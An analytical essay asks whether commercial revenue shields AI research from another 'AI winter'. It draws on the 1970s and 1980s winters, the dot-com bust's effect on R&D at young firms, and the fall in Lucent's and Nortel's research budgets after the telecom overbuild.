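# Whether commercial revenue protects a research field from a funding collapse

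## The argument from revenue, and what counts as a funding collapse

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence research, and interest in it, fall sharply. Accounts of the field usually name two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. AI researchers coined the term in the 1980s by analogy with nuclear winter. They used it for a chain of events they feared, in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, funders would cut their support severely, and serious research would end.

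Many people now argue that a third AI winter is impossible, or close to it, because AI companies have customers and the field no longer depends on grants. Their argument relies on a general idea about technology, that paying customers protect the research behind a product. A research field here means the people, laboratories and projects working to extend a body of methods, not the products that already use those methods. A funding collapse is a fall of at least half in a field's yearly research spending, after inflation, that lasts for years, while smaller falls are called cuts.

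### The claim and its best precedent

The argument from revenue predates ChatGPT. *AI Winter Sets In*, an item from around 2019 in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, found little sign of a winter because "AI is generating significant revenue, creating a sustainable economic model for continued investment". It added that AI research relied less than ever on governments and institutions. At about the same time, a HackerNoon contributor from the AI start-up Talla made the historical part of the argument, that earlier winters came because "things never really made it out of the research lab into real adoption", apart from a few narrow uses.

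Fenollosa (2025) goes further in *The end of the winters*. He grants that share prices are too high but still finds a new winter "pretty much impossible", because he thinks today's models would stay useful for decades even if nobody improved them. In *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, published in October 2026, the journalist Reed Albergotti similarly argues that money will not be what derails AI. In the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?*, the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan replies "It's different just like last time" to the suggestion that this boom is unlike the earlier ones.

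The 1970s are the precedent that best fits the claim. The United States and its allies had funded AI lavishly in the early Cold War, according to Fortune (2025), and the money came from very few sources. According to reports that the historian Thomas Haigh repeats, ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, outspent all the world's other backers of AI combined, and MIT and Stanford received most of its money. The field had produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential, which was perhaps the main reason it was so exposed to the whims of government agencies, according to Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023). ARPA began to cut funding at the start of the decade, according to Technology's Stories, and in 1973 Congress barred it from funding work without a direct military use. In Britain, the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, commissioned a report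 on AI from James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside the field. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, an early critic of the report, explained in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the Council wanted help in deciding on requests for AI grants. Haigh holds that the Council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the leading British centre. In the report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Lighthill offered what he called a lay person's view after two months with the literature. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but opposed the ambitious work that aimed to join the two in a science of machine intelligence. British support for AI then shrank to a few universities, and laboratories that lost their grants had no customers to fall back on.

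Haigh doubts, though, that the field as a whole shrank. Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, while the association grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. He argues that any American slowdown hit hardest at a few famous laboratories, whose members were also the most likely to write memoirs. Membership is a poor measure of funding, so research spending may still have fallen a long way. But the figures are a problem for the argument from revenue. If the 1970s were not a general winter, the only undisputed winter is that of the late 1980s, which followed a boom in corporate purchases of expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules.

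### Four premises

The step from "AI earns money" to "AI research is safe" takes four premises:

1. The revenue covers the research.
2. The revenue outlasts the boom.
3. The firms that earn the revenue have reason to spend it on further research.
4. The research they pay for is the research the field needs.

Revenue is what customers pay, and a firm must first use it to cover the cost of serving them. The remainder, called internal finance, can fund research. If it is smaller than the research budget, the firm has to make up the difference with external finance, by selling shares, borrowing or taking venture capital. A firm with millions of customers can therefore still lose its laboratory if investors stop providing money. Raso (2026), in *I'm Not Convinced The AI Bubble Exists*, bases much of his optimism on one ratio from a securities filing by the AI developer Anthropic, which takes in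 $2.08 for each dollar it spends on computing. The ratio leaves out salaries and, as Raso acknowledges, the cost of building infrastructure, although he reads the same filing as a sign that income has begun to exceed spending on computing and infrastructure combined. The ratio is evidence about the first premise but not the other three.

Revenue can outlast a boom only if customers have a reason to keep paying when money is tight. Commercial entrenchment means that paying customers have built a technology into their work, so that dropping it would be costly. A language model is entrenched at a bank that has reorganised its back office around it, but not at a bank that is running a trial out of its innovation budget. The same sales total includes both. Some revenue also comes from derived demand, which exists only because the customers are themselves expanding. For example, a start-up that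 buys access to a model with venture capital stops buying when that funding stops.

Doubts of this kind were common in the autumn of 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) traced the alarm partly to an MIT study in which 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on their AI spending. Sales have grown fast since, but a customer that has seen no return can leave more easily than one that has rebuilt its back office around AI. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models how innovations spread through networks and finds that a market can go through booms and busts even while its capacity keeps growing, because steady growth leads investors to think opportunity is limitless, so they overbuild. A sudden fall in demand could then bring on a winter. The model cannot settle how loyal AI's actual customers are.

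The case for AI's usefulness weakens the third premise. Fenollosa mainly argues that the models would go on delivering value for decades without improving by even 1%. If that is right, a firm could sell them for decades without a research department. Whether it would do so depends on competition, since a firm that stops improving its model may lose customers to one that keeps improving. It also depends on appropriability, which is how much of the value of its research a firm can keep. Research that rivals copy within weeks is a bad investment even for a very profitable company.

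Even if firms keep spending, they may spend on making existing models cheaper to run and not fund the ideas that the field will need in ten years. There is some historical support for this worry. *AI Winter Sets In* blames the cuts of the 1970s for drying up the supply of basic research, and *NLP Meets the World* (2025), which summarises the computer scientist James Hendler, lists the fall in American government funding in that decade among three conditions behind the winter of the 1980s. If Hendler is right, the shortage of public research money did some of its damage years later, when AI products were selling.

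All four premises have to hold for revenue to protect the field. If one fails, governments or patient investors may still fund the research, but revenue from customers will not have protected it. *Toward a new AI winter?* recommends that governments increase funding for foundational research when private enthusiasm falls.

### Five events that people confuse

A share-price crash is a sharp fall in what investors will pay for a company's shares. It doesn't reduce the company's cash, but it makes selling new shares a poor way to raise money. When capital spending falls, firms buy less long-lived equipment, such as fibre, chips and data centres, and their suppliers lose sales first. When product revenue falls, customers are spending less on the products and services the technology provides.

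Only a fall in research spending counts as a funding collapse. Any of the other falls may cause one, but managers may also cut research without them if they decide that the product is good enough. Slower growth is different because spending is still rising. A research budget that doubled last year and grows by 10% this year is the largest in its history, yet anyone who hired or borrowed expecting another doubling is in trouble. Something like this happened with self-driving cars. Public interest dropped after the cars failed to arrive on time, but funding for the companies exceeded $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average of the preceding decade.

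These differences are easy to miss because writers use "bubble" to mean different things. Fenollosa uses it for share prices. *NLP Meets the World* uses it for public interest that exceeds what AI can do. The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings use it for capital spending that sales may never justify. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026), they note that several independent estimates put the AI revenue firms need by 2030 at five to six times the present level. Research spending could hold up even if all three accounts are right about the bubble they describe. The Cambridge piece, like much of the press coverage it describes, moves from "AI bubbles" to "AI winter" in a single phrase.

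Raso is one of the few writers who distinguish a fall in data-centre spending from a fall in AI sales. He expects the spending to plummet but AI to stay profitable, because he regards data centres as one-off purchases that firms will stop making once they have enough. He probably overstates this, since firms replace ageing chips with better ones every few years, and so some of the spending recurs. Still, data-centre spending could fall without reducing sales or research funding.

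In a hypothetical example, a firm sells $10 billion of AI services in its first year. It spends $4 billion providing them and $3 billion on research, which leaves $3 billion. It raises another $9 billion by selling new shares and spends all $12 billion on data centres. Then its share price falls by 60%, and it stops selling shares.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $100 | $40 | −60% |
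| Money from new shares | $9.0bn | $0 | −100% |
| Capital spending | $12.0bn | $3.5bn | −71% |
| Product revenue | $10.0bn | $11.0bn | +10% |
| Cost of serving customers | $4.0bn | $4.5bn | +13% |
| Research spending | $3.0bn | $3.0bn | 0% |

In the second year the firm pays for everything out of sales. Taking $4.5 billion for serving customers and $3 billion for research from $11 billion leaves $3.5 billion for equipment. Shareholders have lost more than half their money and the builders of data centres have lost most of their orders, while the researchers have the same budget as before. (They may have less room to expand, since AI experiments run on the kind of equipment the firm has stopped buying.)

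The outcome depends on the size of the research budget. If the firm had been spending $8 billion a year on research, its sales would have covered only $6 billion of that in the first year, and shareholders would have supplied the rest. In the second year it would have $6.5 billion for research and equipment together. If it needed the same $3.5 billion of equipment to keep its service running, research would drop to $3 billion, a fall of more than 60%, while customers paid 10% more than the year before. If the budget stayed there for several years, it would count as a funding collapse even though the firm's sales were growing.

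### Where the threshold lies

Estimates of how likely an AI winter is depend heavily on how the forecaster defines one. William Eden forecast a winter because he thought AI systems were too unreliable, would not get much better and would not earn much. Replying to him in *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023), the AI governance researcher Erich Grunewald defined a winter as a drop of at least 50% in yearly global AI investment and gave it a 5% chance of happening by 2030. He cautioned that this estimate had only the authority of a blog post. He thought the earlier winters came mainly from AI's failure to produce impressive results, and that good results would have drawn investment even in a downturn.

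Readers of the post objected that the definition was too easy to meet. One, writing as titotal, guessed that the bust of internet companies after 2000 would meet it, even though people used the internet more every year. Titotal put the chance of such a drop in AI investment above 30%, but gave no date. Another reader pointed out that a global recession could slash spending on AI while development continued at nearly the same pace. Grunewald agreed that investment could halve without a winter "worthy of the name", and said he had chosen a permissive definition to be generous to Eden.

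Grunewald's own comparison cases show that what counts as a winter depends heavily on the cut-off. He cites falls of 49% in corporate AI investment from 2014 to 2015, 48% in venture and private investment in crypto companies from 2018 to 2019, and 24% in solar energy investment from 2011 to 2013. None of these counts as a winter with a 50% cut-off. A 45% cut-off would make 2015 an AI winter, which would surprise most people who worked in the field that year, when deep learning was spreading quickly. A 20% cut-off would give solar energy a winter too. His list also includes British railway shares, which lost about 60% of their value between 1845 and 1850, but that was a crash in share prices, and the railways themselves remained.

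Grunewald's definition also measures investment rather than research spending. Investment can include data centres, venture capital for start-ups that do no research, and takeovers in which one company's shareholders pay another's. An industry made up of firms like the invented one would meet his definition of a winter even with its research budgets intact. The opposite could also happen, if firms closed their laboratories but kept building data centres to serve customers. So his 5% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the chance of a funding collapse, even if it is a good forecast of investment.

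A funding collapse must last for years, because duration matters as much as depth. If research spending doubles in one year and halves in the next, laboratories are back where they were two years earlier, which is hard on the newest recruits but not a disaster for the field. This strict definition favours the argument from revenue, because it excludes some serious losses. A 30% cut that lasted five years would end a great many projects but would not count as a collapse.

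Some writers call the middle ground an "AI autumn", but they disagree on what it is. In titotal's version, investment stays steady, people keep using AI for what it does well, and advances become rarer. Research spending need not fall. Fenollosa, who presented the phrase as his own coinage two years later, describes a harsher version in which capital might dry up and researchers would turn to making smaller and more efficient models. A long enough shortage of capital would be a funding collapse, even if he calls it an autumn. His claim that a winter is impossible is therefore mostly a prediction that the tools will stay useful, which could be true even if the laboratories that made them lost half their budgets.

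## Whether revenue covers the research: the dot-com bust

The dot-com bust was the fall in the shares of internet and other technology companies that began in 2000. Many of these companies had products and paying customers, so the episode is a good test of the first premise, that revenue covers the research. Most of the young ones had listed their shares on the Nasdaq, an American stock exchange. The exchange's index rose from 1,574 at the start of 1998 to a brief peak above 5,000 in 2000, then fell nearly 80%, to about 1,100 in August 2002 (Brown and Petersen, 2007, *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector*). American companies as a whole cut their research by only a few per cent, but young firms that had been paying their researchers with money from new shares cut much more.

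### Why young firms sell shares to pay for research

A bank that lends against a factory can sell the factory if the borrower fails, but research gives the bank much less to sell. Much of the money pays for salaries, and the firm gets knowledge in return, some of which leaves with the staff. Hall (1992), in *Investment and Research and Development at the Firm Level*, found that companies that did more research tended to carry much less debt, and that differences in corporate tax did not explain this.

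Outsiders also find research hard to judge, which Acharya and Xu attribute to uncertainty and to investors knowing much less than the firm. A laboratory's managers can't easily show the public that their research is promising without helping their competitors. Lenders have particular reason to be wary, because they receive only interest if the research succeeds and may lose the whole loan if it fails. Shareholders may also lose everything they put in, but they get a share of the gains.

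That leaves the firm's own sales, but a young firm usually produces on too small a scale to be efficient and is still paying start-up costs. It therefore has little left for research after its other bills, and sometimes its sales don't cover even those. Brown and Petersen studied firms in six high-tech manufacturing industries, including drugs, computers and electronic components. Over the first five years after listing, the average firm spent 117% of its initial assets on research and roughly another 49% on buildings and equipment. Its cash flow before research spending was only 52% of initial assets over the same period, so it could have covered less than half its research from its own business even if it had bought no buildings or equipment. The average firm raised 136% of its initial assets by selling more shares, while the typical firm took on almost no new debt.

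Venture capital helps a firm get started, but venture capitalists usually plan to stay for only three or four years before the firm lists its shares, finds a buyer or closes. They also provide less money than the stock market. Brown and Petersen found that the most successful newer firms in computing and electronics had raised about $20 million each from venture capitalists, on average, and more than $1 billion each from the stock market. Hall (2002), in *The Financing of Research and Development*, concluded that venture capital only partly makes up for the high cost of capital at small, new, innovative firms. She found mixed evidence that large firms face the same problem, though they too prefer to pay for research with their own money.

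### Two firms with the same revenue

Suppose two firms each sell $100 million of equipment a year and spend $30 million on research. The older firm makes and sells its products for $60 million. The younger firm's other lines of business are all smaller, and it is still building its sales force, so the same sales cost it $85 million. That leaves $15 million for research, and the firm raises the other $15 million by selling new shares.

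| $ million | Older firm | Younger firm, selling shares | Younger firm, share sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of making and selling | 60 | 85 | 85 |
| Left over from sales | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| New shares | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Research | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Equipment | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Dividends | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When investors stop buying new shares, the older firm doesn't have to cut anything. Even if its sales and costs both fell by a tenth, it would have $36 million left and could keep its research and equipment budgets unchanged by cutting the dividend to $1 million. The younger firm has lost no customers, but it has only $15 million for research and equipment together. If it needs $3 million of equipment to keep operating, its research budget falls from $30 million to $12 million, a cut of 60%.

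A firm can put off such a cut if it has saved money from earlier share sales. To keep its research at $30 million, the younger firm would need to draw $18 million a year from its reserves, so $36 million would last two years. Firms have good reason to hold reserves, because a firm that dismisses trained researchers loses what it spent on training them, and they may take its ideas to a competitor. Staff costs made up about 54% of American industrial R&D spending in 2003 (Wolfe 2005, *Increase in U.S. Industrial R&D Expenditures Reported for 2003*). *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing* estimates that young firms used their cash to reduce the swings in their research spending by about 75% during the boom and bust in share sales between 1998 and 2002. Because reserves run out, they protect firms much better in a short slump in share sales than in a long one.

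### How far total research fell

The US National Science Foundation has surveyed company R&D since 1953. *Largest Single-Year Decline in U.S. Industrial R&D Expenditures Reported for 2002* (Wolfe, 2004) reports that industrial R&D fell from $198.5 billion in 2001 to $190.8 billion in 2002. This 3.9% drop was the largest in the survey's history before adjusting for inflation. After adjusting for inflation, the drop was 4.9%, smaller than the 6.3% fall between 1969 and 1970. The totals include work that companies did with federal money, but that part was small and fell by only $0.5 billion.

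The survey has weaknesses that matter when the change is this small. The foundation redesigned its sample in 2002, partly to measure yearly changes better, so the two years being compared come from slightly different kinds of sample. Only about 2% of American companies do any R&D, so a sample can easily miss some of them. Later revisions made the fall slightly larger, at 4.0% before adjusting for inflation and 5.6% after. The fall was probably somewhere around 5%, and sampling problems on this scale are very unlikely to have hidden a funding collapse.

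The split between industries is less certain than the total. SSTI, an American organisation that supports technology-based economic development, reported that R&D fell by 11.7% in manufacturing and rose by 4% in other industries, after inflation. The full tables in the National Science Foundation's *Research and Development in Industry* (2006) list manufacturers' R&D as $120.7 billion in 2001 and $109.0 billion in 2002. It fell by $11.7 billion, or 9.7% before inflation, while R&D in other industries rose by $4.0 billion, or 5.2%. Someone may have mistaken billions of dollars for percentages. SSTI's figures are still not far off, since later data show that manufacturers' company-funded R&D, which excludes federal money, fell by 11.6% after inflation.

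Some of the manufacturing decline may have come from the way the foundation classified companies. It assigned each company to the one industry in which it paid the most wages. A computer maker that came to employ more people in sales than in its factories could therefore be reclassified as a wholesaler, along with all of its R&D. When Wolfe reassigned wholesalers' 2003 R&D to the products they sold, the figure for computers and electronics rose from $39.0 billion to $48.7 billion. Similar reclassifications between 2001 and 2002 would have lowered manufacturing's R&D figure and raised those of other industries without changing the total.

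Total research spending also took longer to recover than the first reports suggested. Wolfe announced in 2005 that the rise in 2003 had made up for the earlier decline, and the first estimate for 2003, $204 billion, was above the 2001 total. A year later, the National Science Foundation's *U.S. Industrial R&D Performers Report Increased Expenditures for 2004* (2006) lowered the 2003 figure to $201 billion, just below 2001. The recovery was slower still after adjusting for inflation. Science and Engineering Indicators' *Company-funded and -performed R&D expenditures* (2008) gives a longer series in 2000 prices, in which company-funded R&D fell from $182.8 billion in 2000 to $180.8 billion in 2001 and $170.3 billion in 2002. It stayed at about $172 billion for the next two years and passed its 2001 level only in 2005, when it reached $181.2 billion, still about 1% below 2000.

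Company-funded R&D fell by about 7% from 2000 to 2002 and took roughly three years to recover. The fall followed a boom in which this spending had grown by 70% after inflation between 1994 and 2000. Even at its low point in 2002, it was 3% higher than in 1999. A funding collapse would have taken it back at least to about its 1989 level.

Share sales fell much further than research spending. In the six industries that Brown and Petersen studied, firms that had listed since 1970 sold $45.3 billion of new shares in 2000 and $7.9 billion in 2002, a fall of 83%. Venture capital also shrank, partly because venture capitalists often get their money back when a firm lists its shares. In the same industries, 869 firms first sold shares to the public during the 1990s, but only 261 did so from 2000 to 2004, even though that period includes the peak of the boom.

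### Where the cuts fell

Brown and Petersen compared 1,931 firms that listed their shares between 1970 and 2004 with 254 that had already listed by the start of 1970. The typical newer firm was about six years old when it listed in the 1980s or 1990s and had some 80 employees, but the newer group also includes Intel, Cisco and Dell, which had become very large by 2000. By then the newer firms made almost half the sales in five of the six industries. The exception was drugs, where a new company may wait a decade for approval to sell anything. Many of the newer firms therefore had customers, but most of the young ones didn't make enough profit to pay for their research.

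Brown and Petersen estimated the effect of finance with a statistical model of each firm's research spending relative to its assets. The model predicts this year's figure from last year's figure and its square, together with sales, cash flow and the money raised from new shares. It comes from earlier work on investment in equipment, and it provides a benchmark for a firm that can always raise money. Such a firm adjusts its research gradually, because sudden changes are expensive, so its spending should follow a predictable path from year to year. The established firms came close to that path, and neither cash flow nor share sales made much difference to their research spending.

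The newer firms behaved differently. For each extra dollar they raised from new shares, they spent about 15 cents more on research in the same year, and a separate estimate for 1997–2002 alone gave about 18 cents. Their cash flow had no clear effect. Research at the two groups of firms then developed as follows:

| | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares sold by newer firms (2000 prices) | $8.5bn | $45.3bn | $7.9bn |
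| Research as a share of assets, newer firms: median | 15.4% | 18.2% | 12.8% |
| Research as a share of assets, newer firms: average | 22.9% | 34.8% | 20.4% |
| Research as a share of assets, established firms: median | 8.9% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| Research as a share of assets, established firms: average | 9.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Between 2000 and 2002, research spending as a share of assets at newer firms fell by 30% at the median and 41% on average. Both figures fell below their 1990s levels, so this was more than the end of a temporary boom. The median was still well below its 1990s level in 2004. Research at established firms declined slightly over the whole period, even while share prices were soaring. Newer firms' share sales dropped from an average of 112% of assets in 2000 to 16% in 2002. At an estimated 15 cents of research for each dollar raised, that drop should have reduced their research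 by about 14% of assets, almost exactly the fall in the average. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the estimate was based partly on data from the bust years.

These figures measure research spending as a share of a firm's assets, not in dollars. A firm that raised a lot of cash in 2000 started the next year with more assets, so its ratio would fall even if it kept every researcher. But the figures leave out firms that had gone bankrupt by 2002, whose research had stopped. It isn't obvious which problem is larger. The averages also give a start-up with 80 employees the same weight as Intel, which is one reason they could show deep cuts at the typical newer firm while total spending stayed fairly steady.

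Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing innovation and growth*, used a similar model and found that both cash flow and share sales affected research at young high-tech firms, but that neither had a significant effect at mature ones. The effects at young firms were large enough for changes in the supply of finance to explain most of the R&D boom of the 1990s. Their sample, as described by Martinsson (2009) in *Equity Financing and Innovation*, covered 1990 to 2004 and added software to the six manufacturing industries. A firm counted as young for its first 15 years in a database of listed companies.

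The two studies disagree about cash flow, probably because they include different firms. The 2009 study left out companies whose cash flow added up to a loss over the period, while the 2007 study kept them in. A firm that is losing money cannot pay for research out of its cash flow. When Brown and Petersen kept only firms with at least ten years of data, far fewer of which were losing money, cash flow mattered in their results too. Himmelberg and Petersen's *R&D and Internal Finance* (1991), a study of small high-tech firms, had also found that research rose and fell with the firms' own funds. So young firms relied on share sales, and those with some profit relied on that too.

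### Falling finance or falling opportunity

Another possible explanation for the cuts is that the companies lost faith in what they were working on. Investors had lost faith in it too, which is partly why the Nasdaq fell. Companies that lost faith would have cut their research even with plenty of money in the bank. They would also have sold fewer shares, because they needed less money. Research and share sales would then have fallen together without either causing the other.

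Brown and Petersen tried to rule this out in several ways. They controlled for each firm's sales, so a drop in research that followed a drop in orders should not count as an effect of finance. They also controlled for each industry in each year, which absorbs anything that made research less worthwhile for, say, all makers of electronic components in 2001. To avoid mistaking a sudden change of plan for a change in finance, they used only the variation in share sales that a firm's figures from three and four years earlier could predict.

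Their most persuasive evidence is the comparison with established firms, which worked in the same industries and went through the same crash but had no boom or bust in their research. If the technology had suddenly become less promising, these firms should have cut back too.

This argument is good but not conclusive, because two firms in one industry can face very different prospects. A start-up may have relied on a single product that made sense only if internet traffic kept growing at an enormous rate, while an established computer maker had a dozen other products to improve. An industry-wide adjustment would not capture that difference. The results also depend on the choice of firms. Brown and Petersen left spin-offs out of both groups, so the results for established firms do not include any cuts at Lucent, the telecom equipment maker that AT&T spun off in 1996.

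Martinsson repeated the test on about 700 listed high-tech firms in ten European countries between 1995 and 2004. In Britain the result was much like the American one, with research at newly listed firms following their share sales. Newly listed firms on the Continent also had a boom in share sales, which fell to almost nothing in 2001, and their research rose in the late 1990s as well. But once he allowed for other influences, he found no link between share sales and research there, although research did follow cash flow. He attributes the difference to Continental firms' reliance on banks and Anglo-American firms' reliance on stock markets. He may be right about the cause, but the Continental result still means that research does not always follow a boom and bust in share sales, and that a rise in both at once is weak evidence that one caused the other.

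The financial crisis of 2008 offers a cleaner test of whether losing finance leads firms to cut R&D, because it began in housing and banking and had little to do with the promise of any technology. *Research and/or Development?* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) uses American census data to compare firms by how much they needed to refinance during the crisis. Firms with a greater need made larger cuts to R&D. These firms were short of loans, whereas the dot-com firms were short of buyers for their shares, but the result is some evidence that finance also mattered in 2001 and 2002. Probably the loss of finance caused a good part of the cuts at young firms in those years and worse prospects caused some of the rest. The exact proportions make little difference to the argument from revenue, because the firms' revenue did not prevent the cuts, whichever the cause.

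### How much of the research was exposed

Brown and Petersen estimate that the newer firms in the six industries did about 24% of all research by listed American companies in 2000. If each of these firms had cut its research budget by 30% and other companies had changed nothing, the total would have fallen by about 7%, which is close to the actual fall in company-funded R&D between 2000 and 2002. The match is partly luck, because the largest newer firms had profits to draw on and some companies outside the group also made cuts. Still, the calculation shows how deep cuts at one kind of firm can be compatible with a modest fall overall.

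Total research held up because companies that could pay for it out of their own business did most of it. The same crash would have done far more damage in a field where most research was done by companies that depended on selling new shares. If those companies had done nine-tenths of the research, a 30% cut at each of them would have reduced the total by 27%, and a 60% cut, like the one at the younger firm in the example, would have reduced it by 54%. A 54% fall that lasted several years would have been a funding collapse, even if every firm had kept all its customers.

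## Whether the revenue outlasts the boom: the telecom overbuild

In the dot-com bust, many young firms cut their research because investors stopped buying their shares. Telecom equipment makers, which sold switches, fibre and radio gear to the companies that run telephone and data networks, lost sales as well. Lucent Technologies, the largest equipment maker, lost 71% of its revenue in three years. Yet the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who tracked internet traffic through the boom and the bust, estimated that it was still close to doubling every year in the early 2000s. The second premise of the argument from revenue, that the revenue outlasts the boom, therefore failed for firms whose technology was as useful as ever.

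### Why orders can fall while use grows

Carriers buy equipment largely to add capacity, so their orders depend mostly on how much network use increases. Suppose people use 100 units of a network's capacity in one year, 200 in the next and 250 in the third, and carriers buy only enough equipment to cover each increase. They order 100 units in the second year and 50 in the third, so orders halve even though use grows by a quarter. Slower growth in use is therefore enough to cause a slump in orders, which economists call the accelerator effect.

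Carriers also build ahead of demand, which makes the swings larger. Suppose that in the second year they expect use to double again, so they build a network for 400 units straight away. Use then grows by 25% a year instead.

| Units of capacity | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the network | 200 | 250 | 313 | 391 | 488 |
| Orders, if carriers buy only what they need | 100 | 50 | 63 | 78 | 98 |
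| Orders, if carriers build for 400 in year 2 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88 |

The supplier sells about 388 units over the five years whether or not the carriers build ahead. If they do, it sells 300 of them in the first year and none in the next three. If it hired researchers based on that first year's sales, it would need savings or loans to keep them.

Some equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, so if carriers replaced a tenth of their 400 units each year, orders would fall to 40 rather than to zero. Debt can eliminate many of these replacement orders. A carrier that borrowed to build 400 units but has customers for only 250 still owes interest on the whole network, so it has good reason to keep old equipment running instead of replacing it. If it goes bankrupt, its creditors may sell the network cheaply to a rival, which then needs less new equipment.

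### The boom in building

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required America's regional telephone companies to open their local networks to competitors. By the end of 1999 more than 2,000 new local carriers had raised $82 billion, according to American Affairs' *Who Lost Lucent?*, an essay that argues for a national industrial strategy. The industry's capital spending rose from $56 billion in 1997 to $120 billion in 2000. According to the essay, the new carriers accounted for half of Lucent's sales to carriers.

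When the internet bubble burst, demand for the new facilities slowed and carriers found that they had built too much. According to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), the industry had taken on debts on the order of several trillion dollars, which carriers had to service from rapidly falling revenues. Several large companies failed, and the survivors cut their capital spending drastically. Lucent Technologies reported in its *Annual Report 2002* that capital spending by American wireline carriers had fallen by about 40%. It attributed the fall to excess capacity, bankrupt customers, delays in building networks, a shortage of capital and the general slowdown.

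Established carriers contributed to the collapse along with the reckless newcomers. Lucent's American sales fell by $6.1 billion in the year to September 2001. Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001), its yearly filing with the securities regulator, attributes about half of this fall to its largest customers and most of the rest to the new local carriers. The largest customers included AT&T, Verizon and SBC, established carriers whose subscribers paid them every month. AT&T alone bought $1.7 billion less than the year before.

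Hardly any household or business would have given up the telephone. That protected the carriers' income to some extent, but it protected their suppliers much less, because a carrier with millions of loyal subscribers can go a year without buying a new switch.

### Sales that the supplier paid for

Suppliers also lent customers money to buy equipment from them. Suppose a supplier lends a carrier $100 million, which the carrier spends on the supplier's switches. The supplier can record $100 million of revenue if it reasonably expects repayment, even though the only money it has received so far is its own. If the carrier attracts enough subscribers, it repays the loan, but if it fails, the supplier has given the switches away.

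By 2000 Lucent had extended $1.5 billion of such credit and its Canadian rival Nortel $1.4 billion, according to American Affairs. Some customers reported that Nortel offered to lend them up to 130% of the equipment's cost. Lucent's lending continued to grow, and by September 2001 its customers had drawn $3.0 billion. Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion for expected losses on those loans. Its yearly charge for bad loans and unpaid bills rose from $66 million in 1999 to $505 million in 2000 and $2.2 billion in 2001. Three customers, including the carriers Winstar and One.Tel, accounted for about 60% of the 2001 charge.

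Lucent's cash flow showed warning signs before the bust. The company reported profits of $2.4 billion in 1999 and $1.4 billion in 2000 from the businesses it later kept. In the same two years its operations used up $1.6 billion and $0.7 billion of cash, mainly because unsold stock and customers' unpaid bills were piling up. By September 2000 customers were taking an average of 114 days to pay, 19 days longer than a year earlier. Lucent's revenue, and even its profit, made its research look more affordable than it was.

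Lucent's revenue fell mostly because carriers had stopped expanding, and lending was a smaller part of the problem. Yearly revenue dropped by $20.4 billion between 2000 and 2003, several times the total its customers had borrowed from it. The loans had brought in extra orders during the boom, and Lucent lost some of those orders when it became more selective about lending in 2001. Losses on the loans also used up money that could have paid researchers.

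### What happened to the research budgets

Lucent's R&D spending held up for a year and then fell by more than half. The figures for 1999 to 2003 come from Lucent's 2001 filing and its *Financial Review 2003*, and revenue for 2004 and 2005 comes from Light Reading's *Lucent Posts Q4* (2005). R&D spending for 2004 and 2005 is estimated as four times the first-quarter figure for each financial year in Lucent's *Form 10-Q* (2005).

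| Year to September | Revenue | R&D | R&D as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $27.0bn | $3.5bn | 13% |
| 2000 | $28.9bn | $3.2bn | 11% |
| 2001 | $21.3bn | $3.5bn | 17% |
| 2002 | $12.3bn | $2.3bn | 19% |
| 2003 | $8.5bn | $1.5bn | 18% |
| 2004 | $9.1bn | about $1.2bn | about 13% |
| 2005 | $9.4bn | about $1.1bn | about 12% |

Lucent probably didn't do less research in 2000, since the dip in its R&D spending came largely from lower bonuses, a larger pension credit and a change in accounting rules. In 2001 it increased R&D spending by 11% while its revenue fell by 26%, partly because it had just bought other companies and was developing new wireless and optical products. It could afford this only by selling its power systems business for $2.5 billion and raising another $1.8 billion from preferred shares. It then cut R&D spending by 34% in 2002 and by 36% in 2003.

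About a quarter of the fall in Lucent Technologies' revenue in 2002 came from selling businesses, mostly its optical fibre business. Researchers in a business that is sold may keep their jobs under the new owner, so the field can lose less than the company does. But Lucent attributed its R&D cuts mainly to staff reductions and to products it had dropped. Its revenue in 2003 was also 55% below its 1997 level of $18.7 billion, so it had lost much more than it gained in the last years of the boom.

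Lucent's R&D spending fell by 58% between 2001 and 2003 and did not recover in the next two years. The decline was as deep and lasting as a funding collapse in a research field, though it happened within one company. Lucent's cut of $1.2 billion in 2002 was about a tenth as large as the fall in all American manufacturers' R&D that year. The comparison is rough because some of Lucent's spending was abroad and its financial year ended in September.

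Nortel's figures are harder to compare from year to year because it restated its accounts for 2001 and 2002, as Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* explains, and later those for 2003 and 2004. After completing the restatements, Nortel reported revenue of $10.5 billion for 2005, close to Lucent's, but it spent a considerably larger share on R&D. Nortel Networks' *Form 10-Q* (2005) lists $474 million of R&D against $2.5 billion of revenue for the first three months of 2005, or 19%. In the previous three months, Lucent had spent $279 million out of $2.3 billion, or 12%. Nortel thus spent 70% more on R&D than a rival with about the same sales, which suggests that revenue limits a research budget but doesn't determine it.

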